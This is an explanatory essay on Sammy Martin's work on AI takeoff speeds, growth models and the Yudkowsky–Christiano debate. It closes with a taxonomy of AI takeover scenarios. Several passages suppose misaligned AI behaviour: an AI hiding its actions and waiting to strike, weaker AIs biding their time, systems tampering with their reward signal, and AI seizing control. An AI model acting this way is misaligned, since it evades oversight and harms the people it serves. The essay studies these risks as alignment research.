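# Sammy Martin on Continuous and Discontinuous AI Progress

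## The debate over AI takeoff before 2020

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI approaches roughly human-level ability and then goes far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long this period will last and whether it will include a sudden jump. The answer affects what people can do about the risks. A smooth takeoff would give people a chance to see weaker systems misbehave and correct them before stronger ones arrive, whereas a sudden one could give a single project a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world.

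Sammy Martin, an AI safety researcher who posts as SDM on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, joined the debate in 2020. Much of Martin's early writing sorts out and then models positions that others, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had already taken.

Two terms recur throughout the debate. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier. The second idea predates the field concerned with its risks. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat humans at all such activities would design even better machines.

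### Speed and smoothness

Whether takeoff is fast and whether progress is continuous are separate questions, though people long treated them as one. Takeoff is fast if it takes little calendar time. Progress is continuous if AI capability follows one trend, however steep. It is discontinuous if it switches to a new growth mode, which would appear as a sudden jump in capability or in its rate of change.

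Progress can be fast or slow, and either can be continuous or discontinuous. A savings account that pays 1% interest, an example from the Princeton CITP blog, grows exponentially but slowly and continuously. The face of Mount Everest is steep but continuous, since every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. Scott Alexander uses that comparison in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* to describe Tom Davidson's forecast of fast, continuous progress, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Computer chess shows a slow trend with a discontinuity. In 2007 the record rating jumped by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A pile of uranium is an example of fast, discontinuous change, because it reacts very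 little until someone adds the last few bricks that make it critical, and then the reaction grows rapidly.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 6*, summarise his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow takeoff" would last a few years, so it would be moderate under Bostrom's scheme, though most people outside the debate would call it terrifyingly quick.

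### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

In 2008 Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity in AI progress. Hanson, as Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and each invention helping with the next.

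Yudkowsky's central argument, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), concerns feedback. Reinvesting the interest on bonds produces compound growth, whereas spending it gives only steady returns. Natural selection improved brains, and brains improved technology, but in both cases the thing doing the improving stayed roughly constant. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would improve its own ability to make improvements. These improvements would either peter out, each yielding too little to produce the next, or build on one another in a rapid increase in intelligence that Yudkowsky called "FOOM". He thought a gradual climb on a human timescale very unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate throughout, even as the hardware changed.

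In the comments, one reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual takeoff while admitting that no mathematics would predict the trajectory. He replied that you can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing where the asteroid will go. A stronger objection in the comments was that the growth rate in the compound-interest equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow cases from explosive ones. To conclude that AI would either fizzle or explode, Yudkowsky needed an estimate of how strong the feedback would be, and the post doesn't give one.

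The second argument comes from evolution. Chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, past which a few final changes to a mind's design turn a passable thinker into an extraordinary one. He wrote that the history only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because the two lineages had time for a long cascade of adaptations, the decisive change may have been in motivation (more curious individuals, for example), and none of this necessarily applies to machines that programmers build.

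*Hard Takeoff* also lists ways in which a slowly improving AI could suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. If it takes over poorly secured computers on the internet or rents more, every later improvement runs on far more hardware, and a stalled process may become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky expected the largest discontinuity when an AI came to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. This last claim matters most to the later debate because it ties self-improvement to a particular ability that a system either has or lacks.

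### Christiano's case for continuity

Ten years later, Christiano (2018) argued for the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*. His argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse version of a hugely powerful AI would have nearly as much effect on the world. He concluded that weaker systems will already have changed the world a great deal by the time AGI arrives.

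Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before anyone has AI that radically speeds up AI research, they will have AI that speeds it up significantly, and before that, AI that speeds it up a little. This is compatible with much of Yudkowsky's feedback argument. Both men expected progress to accelerate explosively once AI reached a high enough level, but they disagreed about what would happen before then. This is why Christiano claimed, counterintuitively, that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact *sooner*, because the upheaval starts with the weaker systems.

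Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution had not optimised chimpanzees for usefulness. It selected them for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for skill at science or technology. An ability that is not being optimised can leap when the target changes. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more steadily. I. J. Good's machine would still arrive, but after a series of cruder machines that people had already put to work. The reply weakens the analogy without showing that intelligence has no threshold. It offers a different explanation of the same leap, so a reader who finds both explanations plausible has reason to move only part of the way towards Christiano's view.

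The second premise is weaker. A program may contain nineteen of the twenty ideas it needs and still do nothing of value. Yudkowsky attacked this step when he and Christiano went through the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano himself named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern.

Christiano proposed a way to check who was right. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires sustained growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious to everyone.

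The test is less demanding than it sounds, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. With human output as one unit, the whole economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from one unit to three, taking the total from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from 1/81 of a unit to one, so the total had already risen from about one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output pushes that rise past a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as "slow", even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to about 75% in five years. The test also measures output, which depends on factories, regulators and customers as well as on what AI can do, so a sudden jump in capability could take years to show up in the statistics.

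### How often technologies jump

On 24 February 2018, the day Christiano's essay appeared, Grace (2018) announced in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that her research group, AI Impacts, had collected arguments for a jump near AGI, along with replies. The group measured a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. It found that jumps of more than about ten years were rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished searching.

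That count leaves out measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a given make represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, but that jump is unimportant. AGI, however, might be the first entry in a new class, so the low base rate may be the wrong place to start. The group answered that anything important about AGI should also affect older and broader measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that new technologies rarely make those measures jump.

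AI Impacts also doubted that positive feedback alone was a good argument for a discontinuity. Positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. Even a loop that did would not strictly produce a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little quicker than the last. AI Impacts still considered the question open. Grace found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, but many people who had thought about it disagreed, so she concluded that she was probably missing something.

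### Two growth equations

Yudkowsky distrusted mathematical forecasts of takeoff, but that same December he wrote down a toy model, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Computer speed was doubling about every eighteen months, so in suitable units speed is e^t, where t is calendar time. Now suppose the chip engineers are themselves software, running on the chips they design. Progress then depends on the time they experience, y, and they experience more of it per calendar year as the chips improve:

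dy/dt = e^y

In a step-by-step calculation, the first doubling of speed takes eighteen months. The second also takes eighteen months of the engineers' own time, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes nine calendar months. The third takes four and a half. The total never exceeds thirty-six months, however many doublings follow. The exact solution, y = −ln(C − t), also goes to infinity at a fixed date C. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and meant it only to show how strongly feedback bends a curve. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had built the same kind of model by assuming that computers alone produce new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed.

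Bostrom's version separates effort from difficulty. The rate at which a system's intelligence I improves equals *optimisation power*, the effort going into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, its resistance to improvement. In *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) Martin fills in the terms. Let the outside world apply a constant effort c. Intelligence, with computing speed as a stand-in, has grown exponentially all the same, which under constant effort requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises, as 1/I. Dividing c by 1/I gives

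dI/dt = cI

which is ordinary exponential growth. When the system becomes able to improve itself, its own intelligence joins the effort, which becomes c + I, and

dI/dt = cI + I²

The extra term changes the growth from exponential to *hyperbolic*. Under the first equation, the percentage growth rate is always c, so every doubling takes the same time. Under the second, it is c + I, which rises as I grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Once I is much larger than c, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For example, doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If self-improvement switches on when the system's own contribution equals the outside world's (I = c), I reaches infinity in exactly the time that one doubling took before.

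Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord adds that the infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous, when in practice it comes in rounds, in each of which a system is designed, trained and then used to design the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can fit before any given date, so growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by any date.

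The assumption that recalcitrance falls is a more serious weakness. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) works out that a self-improving system grows only exponentially if recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy discoveries are made first, growth approaches a straight line and there is no explosion. The figure of 1/I assumes constant effort, but Ord notes that sustaining the trend in computer chips has taken more and more labour and capital. Some of the past exponential growth therefore came from rising effort, so the derivation supports the I² term less strongly than it seems to.

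Neither equation shows whether the change would be sudden. Bostrom's model has a break because it adds the I² term all at once at AGI, while Martin's equation adds it gradually.

### MacAskill's remark

Christiano also differed from the older arguments on how things might go wrong. He described many systems, each somewhat misaligned with human interests, gradually acquiring more power, rather than a single AI exploding in capability and seizing control. The philosopher Will MacAskill drew attention to the change on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said he did not know how widely people held each argument, but "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". People still concluded that AI poses a unique danger, but their reasons seemed to have changed, which might mean that the field had never been clear about its basic assumptions.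 Martin's first post on takeoff, in 2020, was partly a reply to MacAskill.

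## 2020: the case for fast but continuous progress

In February 2020 Martin published *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* in response to MacAskill. Martin thought the best-known arguments for a discontinuous jump showed only that progress would be fast. On this reading, MacAskill had correctly noticed a loss of confidence in the jump, but the case for fast progress still held.

### The default from other technologies

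Like Christiano, Martin starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. This is because most technologies combine many small inventions and work tolerably without some of them. Each invention may go abruptly from useless to useful, but the technology's total usefulness increases smoothly with effort. Guns developed this way. The first ones were worse than crossbows. The arquebus of the 15th century did more damage and was easier to use, but fired slowly and was much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. Progress sped up a great deal in the Industrial Revolution without breaking from the trend.

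Aircraft don't fit the pattern. The Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession, testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel, building a light enough engine and working out how to control the machine. Apart from gliders, there isn't much between flying and not flying, but Martin attributed most of the jump to how few people were working on the problem. Nuclear weapons are a clearer exception, because a chain reaction needs many breakthroughs at once however many people are trying. Martin illustrated this with a Manhattan Project that had uranium centrifuges but no Monte Carlo simulations of the implosion. The history is wrong, since the project enriched its uranium by other means and the Monte Carlo method came after the war, but the physical argument doesn't depend on the example.

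So predicting a jump requires a specific reason. AI Impacts called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low", but Martin thought there were enough historical cases that anyone predicting one did not face a colossal burden of proof.

Martin thought the aircraft explanation could not apply to AGI, since AGI would be so valuable that people would build and sell inferior versions as soon as they could. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is an awkward case for this argument. Matthew Barnett, who had defended a similar view in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), accepted that AlphaGo was a discontinuity, and guessed that DeepMind had spent far more on Go than anyone else. He expected smaller funding gaps for economically useful systems. A commenter replied that very few groups were then aiming explicitly at AGI, and DeepMind was by far the best funded of them, so the same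 thing could happen again if AGI was closer than most people suspected. The commenter found this story implausible overall. Still, the value of AGI would motivate rivals to invest enough to limit a project's lead only if they believed AGI was within reach.

### Why self-improvement does not imply a jump

Martin accepted that progress would be very fast once AI beat humans at improving AI. But this argument only gives a condition under which growth must be rapid. It doesn't explain how growth would speed up from its present low rate. Predicting a jump requires the further claim that the ability to self-improve arrives all at once, so that systems just below some level would make a few improvements and stop, while systems just above it would keep going.

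Martin illustrated the gap with a graph from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's curve has two sudden changes of slope, one when AI reaches the human baseline and another when AI does most of the work of improving itself. Martin drew a second curve over it that is about as steep as Bostrom's once AI is superhuman. Before then, his curve accelerates steadily and reaches human level sooner, because weaker AI already helps a little with research.

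This was also the reply to MacAskill. Christiano had said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that safety researchers roughly agreed about explosive progress at human level and disagreed mainly about what came before. In Christiano's view, a superhuman AI dropped into a world with no other AI would still improve itself explosively, as in the old scenario. Martin therefore saw the newer arguments as a natural continuation of the older ones. Once people had a condition for explosive growth, they began to ask what progress would look like before it was met.

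The reply is more convincing about growth than about harm, because a government might prepare very differently for the two kinds of catastrophe that MacAskill had contrasted. Martin added that explosive growth and the *orthogonality thesis* (the idea that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal) are together enough to make alignment a serious problem in both cases. Both camps therefore have reason to worry, but they still disagree about what would go wrong.

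### Human evolution and the generality threshold

Martin accepted Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee argument, and added that the leap would suggest a threshold only if evolution had selected steadily for general intelligence. On this account, evolution selected for intelligence only occasionally, and when that selection briefly became strong, intelligence grew quickly but continuously. Human intelligence thus resembles the aeroplane, in that a burst of effort followed long neglect.

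A commenter asked for the source of the claim that evolution briefly switched to selecting for intelligence. They had thought it always optimises for reproductive fitness. Martin replied that it does, but that the traits which improve fitness change over time, and he cited Christiano's essay as the source. The commenter had expected a source from biology, and without one the claim is a plausible conjecture.

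Martin also thought one of Christiano's own arguments from evolution was weak. Evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be beneficial, so there must be a continuous path to general intelligence. Christiano took this as a reason to expect continuous progress in AI. Martin replied that the continuous path may not be the easiest, and that Christiano had argued elsewhere that AI developers are doing something quite unlike what evolution did.

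The other side had never relied on steady selection either. In a comment on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, someone who wrote for MIRI said that Yudkowsky and a colleague had made the same point about evolution when explaining why they expected a *fast* takeoff. If even humans are poorly optimised for science, AI could overtake them sooner than the phrase "human-level" suggests. The two sides still disagreed about whether AI able to do science would come from a few events of the form "we didn't know how to do this, and now we do", or from a long series of minor ones.

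Martin tried to make this concrete with a list from the computer scientist Stuart Russell of abilities that AI still lacked: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. If an AI were good at the first three but mediocre at the last, Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with an AI that had all four. MIRI would expect it to be much less capable, as a bomb with slightly too little uranium is much less powerful than one with enough. Martin leaned towards Christiano's view, but wrote, "How seriously to take this intuition, I don't know."

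A missing ability on the list could cause more than one kind of jump. A breakthrough in cumulative learning might raise capability directly, or it might push a system past the point at which self-improvement takes off. A breakthrough in language comprehension might let an AI read every existing book and suddenly use the knowledge in them. Martin noted that someone writing the list in 1960 would have included perception and logical reasoning. Those two arrived separately and were each useful on their own, which fits the continuous view, but the argument is about what happens when the last item arrives.

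### What depends on the answer

If AI improves in small steps, people can use each generation to help check the next. Martin had in mind schemes such as *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which groups of weaker AIs supervise a stronger one. These could work even in a very short takeoff, as long as there were always intermediate systems. After a large jump, the supervisors would be far too weak to check the new system, and developers would have to give the AI the right values on the first attempt. *Takes on takeoff* adds that safety research done before a jump may not apply to systems built after it, and may give people a false sense of security.

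Small steps don't guarantee that supervision will work. Barnett suggested that under continuous takeoff, developers could more or less shut down misbehaving systems as they appeared. One commenter replied that a misaligned AI too weak to win has no reason to rebel and can wait. If the usual way of building AI always produces misaligned systems, the commenter argued, most of the supervisors will eventually be misaligned too. Another commenter described a tragedy of the commons in which each company gains a lot by deploying one more misaligned system and adds only a little to the total risk, until the systems' combined power passes a point that nobody could have predicted.

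In a comment on the same essay, Martin wrote that continuous takeoff was more likely than the alternative, but held this view with "low confidence". A badly managed continuous takeoff still seemed "an extreme danger", because it could be too late to solve many problems in the year they arose. In another comment, Martin imagined the whole field settling on one method, such as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI learns what a human wants by working with them. As the systems grow more capable, they begin tampering with their own reward signal. The flaw is too deep to remove, so developers can only patch it, and failures build up to a catastrophe within a couple of years. Everyone can see what is happening, but replacing the method would have required years of research that nobody did.

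The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had proposed some warning signs that AGI was near, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. One was success on Winograd schemas, sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In another comment from early 2020, Martin pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had already raised the best score from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for humans, and called this a good lesson in how the speed of progress can surprise people. The gain closed a little over a quarter of the gap. It is better evidence of fast progress than of continuous progress, because one model made it in a single step, and two scores are too few to show whether that step was large relative to the trend.

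One commenter on the February post doubted that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress describes anything real. The commenter argued that the whole passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instantaneous on evolutionary timescales, and that an AI that took over the universe in a millisecond might still look smooth at a fine enough resolution. Martin replied that the distinction is a high-level one, about whether events continue an existing trend, and is more useful for making predictions than for describing the past. The mechanism could also show whether progress was discontinuous, as it would be if weaker systems fizzled out when they tried to improve themselves and slightly stronger ones didn't.

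Whether progress counts as continuous depends on which trend is extended. Martin treated 10,000 years of world output as a single hyperbolic curve, so that even the Industrial Revolution counted as continuous. Barnett had pointed out in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that extrapolating from the 18th century would have given much too low an estimate for the 19th. Martin conceded that the choice of trend might depend on how one reads history. Scott Alexander had argued that hyperbolic growth stopped when extra wealth no longer produced extra researchers, and that AI could restart it by letting money buy researchers again. If Alexander was right, an AI boom would return the world to its old trend; otherwise, it would count as a new growth mode.

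The second objection was to Martin's statement that calendar time matters more than continuity. A commenter answered that discontinuities determine which research agendas can work at all, while calendar time has very little influence on them. The commenter seems right about alignment research, and Martin's own point about supervision is the best argument for this view. But governments need time to act however smooth progress is, though the commenter suspected that continuity would be crucial for institutions too.

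### The June 2020 model

Four months later, *Modelling Continuous Progress* turned the February argument into an equation, in which Bostrom's self-improvement term comes in gradually:

dI/dt = cI + s·f(I)·I²

f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI)))

As before, I is the system's intelligence and c is the outside world's constant effort. The new term f(I) is the fraction of its own intelligence that the system can usefully apply to improving itself. It follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and passes one half at I_AGI, the level of intelligence that represents AGI in the model. The parameter d sets how sudden the change is. With a small d, the fraction rises gently over a wide range of I, and as d goes to infinity the curve becomes a step, which is Bostrom's scenario. At d = 0 the formula gives a constant one half, but Martin set f(I) to zero by hand to represent no self-improvement. The parameter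 s sets how powerful self-improvement is once it begins. When s is above 1, the system contributes more effort than its intelligence alone would suggest.

Suddenness (d) and speed (s) are now separate settings, a separation that was the point of the February post. With s = 0.1, takeoff is much slower even if self-improvement arrives fairly abruptly. Lowering d makes the transition smoother and earlier. In one set of runs, the system reached AGI at time 1.5 with d = 0.5, but only after time 2 with a sharp step. This matches Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner.

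Martin then checked the model against Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. To meet this definition, Martin had to set s fairly high as well as keep d low. The example uses s = 5, c = 1, a starting intelligence of 1 and I_AGI = 3. Without self-improvement, each doubling takes about 0.7 units of time. Martin made what the post calls the "irresponsible assumption" that I stands for the size of the world economy, and set those 0.7 units equal to the economy's current doubling time of about 23 years. The table compares Martin's reported doubling times with values recalculated from the equation, using d = 1 for the continuous case.

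| | Continuous, as reported | Continuous, recalculated | Sharp step, as reported | Sharp step, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 9 years | 10 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| Second doubling | 4 years | 3.4 years | 23 years | 14 years |
| Third doubling | about 1 year | 0.9 years | about 1 year | 0.8 years |

The continuous figures match Martin's well enough, but the second doubling in the run with a sharp step does not. The economy grows from 2 to 4 in that doubling and the step comes at 3, so the doubling takes 14 years, about thirteen and a half of ordinary growth and then six months of explosive growth. Moving the step to 4 would give doublings of 23, 23 and 0.8 years, close to what Martin reported. With the step at either point, the growth rate rises sixteenfold at once without a four-year doubling beforehand, whereas the continuous run has one and so passes Christiano's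 test.

The recalculation also shows a problem with the continuous run. With d = 1, self-improvement already adds 60% to the growth rate at the start, so the run doesn't begin at today's 3% a year. It reaches the AGI level after about 13 years, compared with 36 with a sharp step, but part of that lead comes from its higher initial growth rate.

The model can't predict whether progress will be continuous, because the user chooses d. It shows only that a gradual version of Bostrom's equation behaves as Christiano said it would. Martin acknowledged that he did little tuning and that the example uses the second set of parameters he tried. The result also depends on Bostrom's assumption that improvements get easier as intelligence rises, and the model reduces intelligence to a single number.

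In the 2021 discussion *Mathematical models of progress*, Martin described a scenario that the equation leaves out, in which each improvement is so much harder than the last that AI brings faster exponential growth but no explosion. Dividing f(I) by I produces this scenario. The growth rate then rises from c to c + s, suddenly or gradually depending on d, and stays there. Ord's later work *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds an intermediate case, growth proportional to I·log(I), which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The explosion in Martin's model therefore depends on the choice of I².

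The model also leaves out physical limits, as Martin later agreed when a commenter raised them, so a real curve could go nearly vertical only for a while. Nor does it represent experiments separately. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* distinguishes the labour of designing better algorithms from the computing power needed to test them, and holds computing power constant. In that setup, even a large number of AI researchers may have to wait for computers to run their tests, whereas in Martin's equation more intelligence always leads directly to more progress.

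### Sudden from the outside

Barnett commented on the June post that the two camps mainly disagreed about whether takeoff would happen in one project or across the whole world. Martin thought this disagreement followed from the one over jumps, because if self-improvement is all-or-nothing, the first project to get it will leave everyone else behind. But Martin also allowed that a lead of a few months could have the same effect without any jump, if progress were fast enough. Either case would be what Martin called a *practical discontinuity*, in which a single project seems to the rest of the world to explode out of nowhere.

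Martin conceded that the model's graphs pointed this way, since even most of the continuous runs had "a fairly abrupt and steep growth curve". Martin also suspected that the camps disagreed, perhaps by orders of magnitude, about how fast progress would be once self-improvement was under way. *Continuity assumptions* notes that a steep continuous cliff looks like a step from a distance, although the two are fundamentally different. In the worked example, the continuous run goes from the AGI level to infinity in about two and a half years, and the run with a sharp step takes about two. Almost all the extra warning in the continuous case comes earlier, while growth is picking up but AI is still below human level.

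## 2021 to 2022: the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate and AI takeover scenarios

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about the years before human-level AI. On 14 September Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay passage by passage, and the two then debated it. Christiano expected weaker AI to speed up economic growth for years before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky mainly predicted that growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that better AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design was no longer what delayed vaccines. He also thought that a small gain in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything before striking.

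The two had trouble finding a test. Yudkowsky was willing to dispute Christiano's four-year doubling, but nobody could check it until takeoff was under way. Evidence from existing AI was hard to interpret. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), a later transcript, Yudkowsky offered one result in October as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought it would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. A single surprising program is weak evidence unless both people have said beforehand how often they expect such surprises.

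### Martin's reading of the debate

Martin commented that Yudkowsky and Christiano often made predictions about different things, although their views had to conflict about some events. He traced the dispute to whether there is a *core of generality*, something that makes any mind that has it good at a very wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that a quick route to this core exists. He can imagine a slower route, but nobody has seen one, and it would have to be slow enough for the economy to double over four years along the way. Christiano gives evolution much less weight and thinks AI already shows partial generality. One example is DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which Martin called "insect-brained" but better than a chimpanzee at chess or Go.

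If intelligence has no core, there are many ways to improve any useful measure, and well-funded developers will take the best ones first, so the measure rises steadily. If it has a core, the way to reach it is a huge secret that someone could stumble on. Yudkowsky had no unusual forecast for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, because he thought it uninformative about the abilities that matter. Martin suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano start from a narrow intelligent behaviour that one expected to emerge more suddenly than the other did, and find a clear measure of it that they could bet on before takeoff.

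Martin first wrote that Christiano might find the idea of a landscape of possible minds incoherent. After a discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, he withdrew this claim, because one can at least describe the range of programs that a randomly initialised neural network might be. He wrote instead that Christiano trusts arguments from such abstractions less than Yudkowsky does.

Martin also asked whether it was reasonable to doubt a theory that explains the past well but makes no new predictions. A commenter speaking for Yudkowsky's side answered that powerful theories such as Newtonian gravity should make new predictions, but that things like probability theory need not. The claim that there is a core of generality seems closer to Newtonian gravity, because it is about how particular machines will behave, so the answer is a weak excuse for the lack of a test.

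Martin had suspected for some time that the dispute came down to this. In early 2020, after reading that Yudkowsky now considered self-improvement less central to the case for a jump, Martin asked someone from MIRI whether a threshold of generality had taken its place. The 2021 comment sets out both chains of reasoning without endorsing either.

### The MTAIR map of takeoff

Martin had also contributed to Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project that used modelling software to break arguments about AI risk into linked questions, so that the answers to some would change the estimated likelihood of various disasters. He co-wrote its chapter on takeoff, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), with Daniel Eth. The chapter concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or can quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing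 tasks that people do.

Martin and Eth compared four positions. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion and also a separate jump in capability around HLMI. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. Hanson expects neither, but thinks the economy will come to double every few weeks or months. A sceptic also expects neither, and thinks the economy will take years or longer to double. The comparison relies on Martin and Eth's interpretation of other people's public views and doesn't include Martin's own.

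Martin's 2020 model left out the possibility that AI could jump to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or from HLMI to something far more capable, without improving itself.

Whether AI leaps to HLMI depends on what developers still lack at the end. If they lack computing power, AI will leap if a system with slightly too little of it is much less capable. If they lack ideas, the last idea might be a "missing gear" without which the rest does very little. Whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain on a computer, is probably like this, since 99% of the work would bring far less than 99% of the abilities. If there is no missing gear, a leap is more likely when few breakthroughs remain, because the last one then has to advance AI further. Martin and Eth counted three major paradigms in AI so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized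 breakthroughs. By "few" remaining, they meant at most two more paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs.

On this account, short timelines are evidence for a jump, because if HLMI is close there can't be many breakthroughs left. This follows only if breakthroughs are all about the same size. It also doesn't follow if none remain, a case that Martin and Eth counted under "few", because there would be no last breakthrough to cause a jump. Whether one happened would then depend on the effect of extra computing power.

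A leap beyond HLMI could come from a *hardware overhang*, in which the world already has far more computing power than the first HLMI needs, so its owners can immediately copy it or run it faster. Martin and Eth did not think an overhang was enough by itself, because AI that approached human level slowly would gradually use up the spare computing power. But if something else caused a jump, the overhang would make it much larger.

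An intelligence explosion requires that improvements not become steeply harder to find, that there be no ceiling just above human level, and that research depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. One could also happen through hardware, with AIs designing better chips that run more AIs, which then design even better chips. The explosion could begin as soon as HLMI arrives or after a period of slower growth.

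If there is an explosion, the model assumes that the economy also grows hyperbolically. Otherwise, the economy switches to a new exponential rate. Martin and Eth estimated that rate from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which alone would suggest a doubling time of perhaps days to weeks, and then adjusted it for how hard further improvements look. Slow politics and regulation could lengthen the doubling time considerably, and Martin and Eth thought this part of the model needed much more detail. A jump around HLMI affects how many projects end up with the technology, but it is not listed as an input to the speed of growth. The model therefore keeps suddenness and speed separate, as Martin's 2020 posts did.

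The model's biggest simplification is treating intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity. Martin and Eth gave an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose ten times as much computing power takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test, exactly on trend. The smaller model can plan a day ahead and write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Usefulness has jumped even though accuracy improved smoothly. Evidence about how AI improves with computing power comes almost entirely from test scores. Smooth scores support Christiano less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky could accept every forecast of perplexity and still expect a jump.

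### Seven takeover scenarios

Martin also wrote two posts on *AI takeover* in September 2021, the first with Sam Clarke, who helped with the second. The posts start from disaster stories that others had written and identify the assumptions each one requires. They define a takeover as any outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future.

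Clarke and Martin found that three variables were enough to distinguish seven well-known scenarios: whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems are misaligned. In *outer* misalignment, developers train the AI on an objective that rewards the wrong thing. In *inner* misalignment, the AI learns a different goal from the one it was trained on, as humans evolved to care about many things besides having children.

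| Scenario | Sudden jump? | One system or many | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash Economy | Yes | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | No | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | No | One | Varies |

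"Brain in a box" is the classic story from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Christiano wrote both parts of "What failure looks like" and the "alignment failure story". Participants in a survey aimed at leading AI safety and governance researchers estimated that "Brain in a box" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" covered about half of all existential catastrophes from AI.

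Clarke and Martin called the scenarios "fast" or "slow" according to whether capability suddenly departs from its past trend, not how much calendar time passes.

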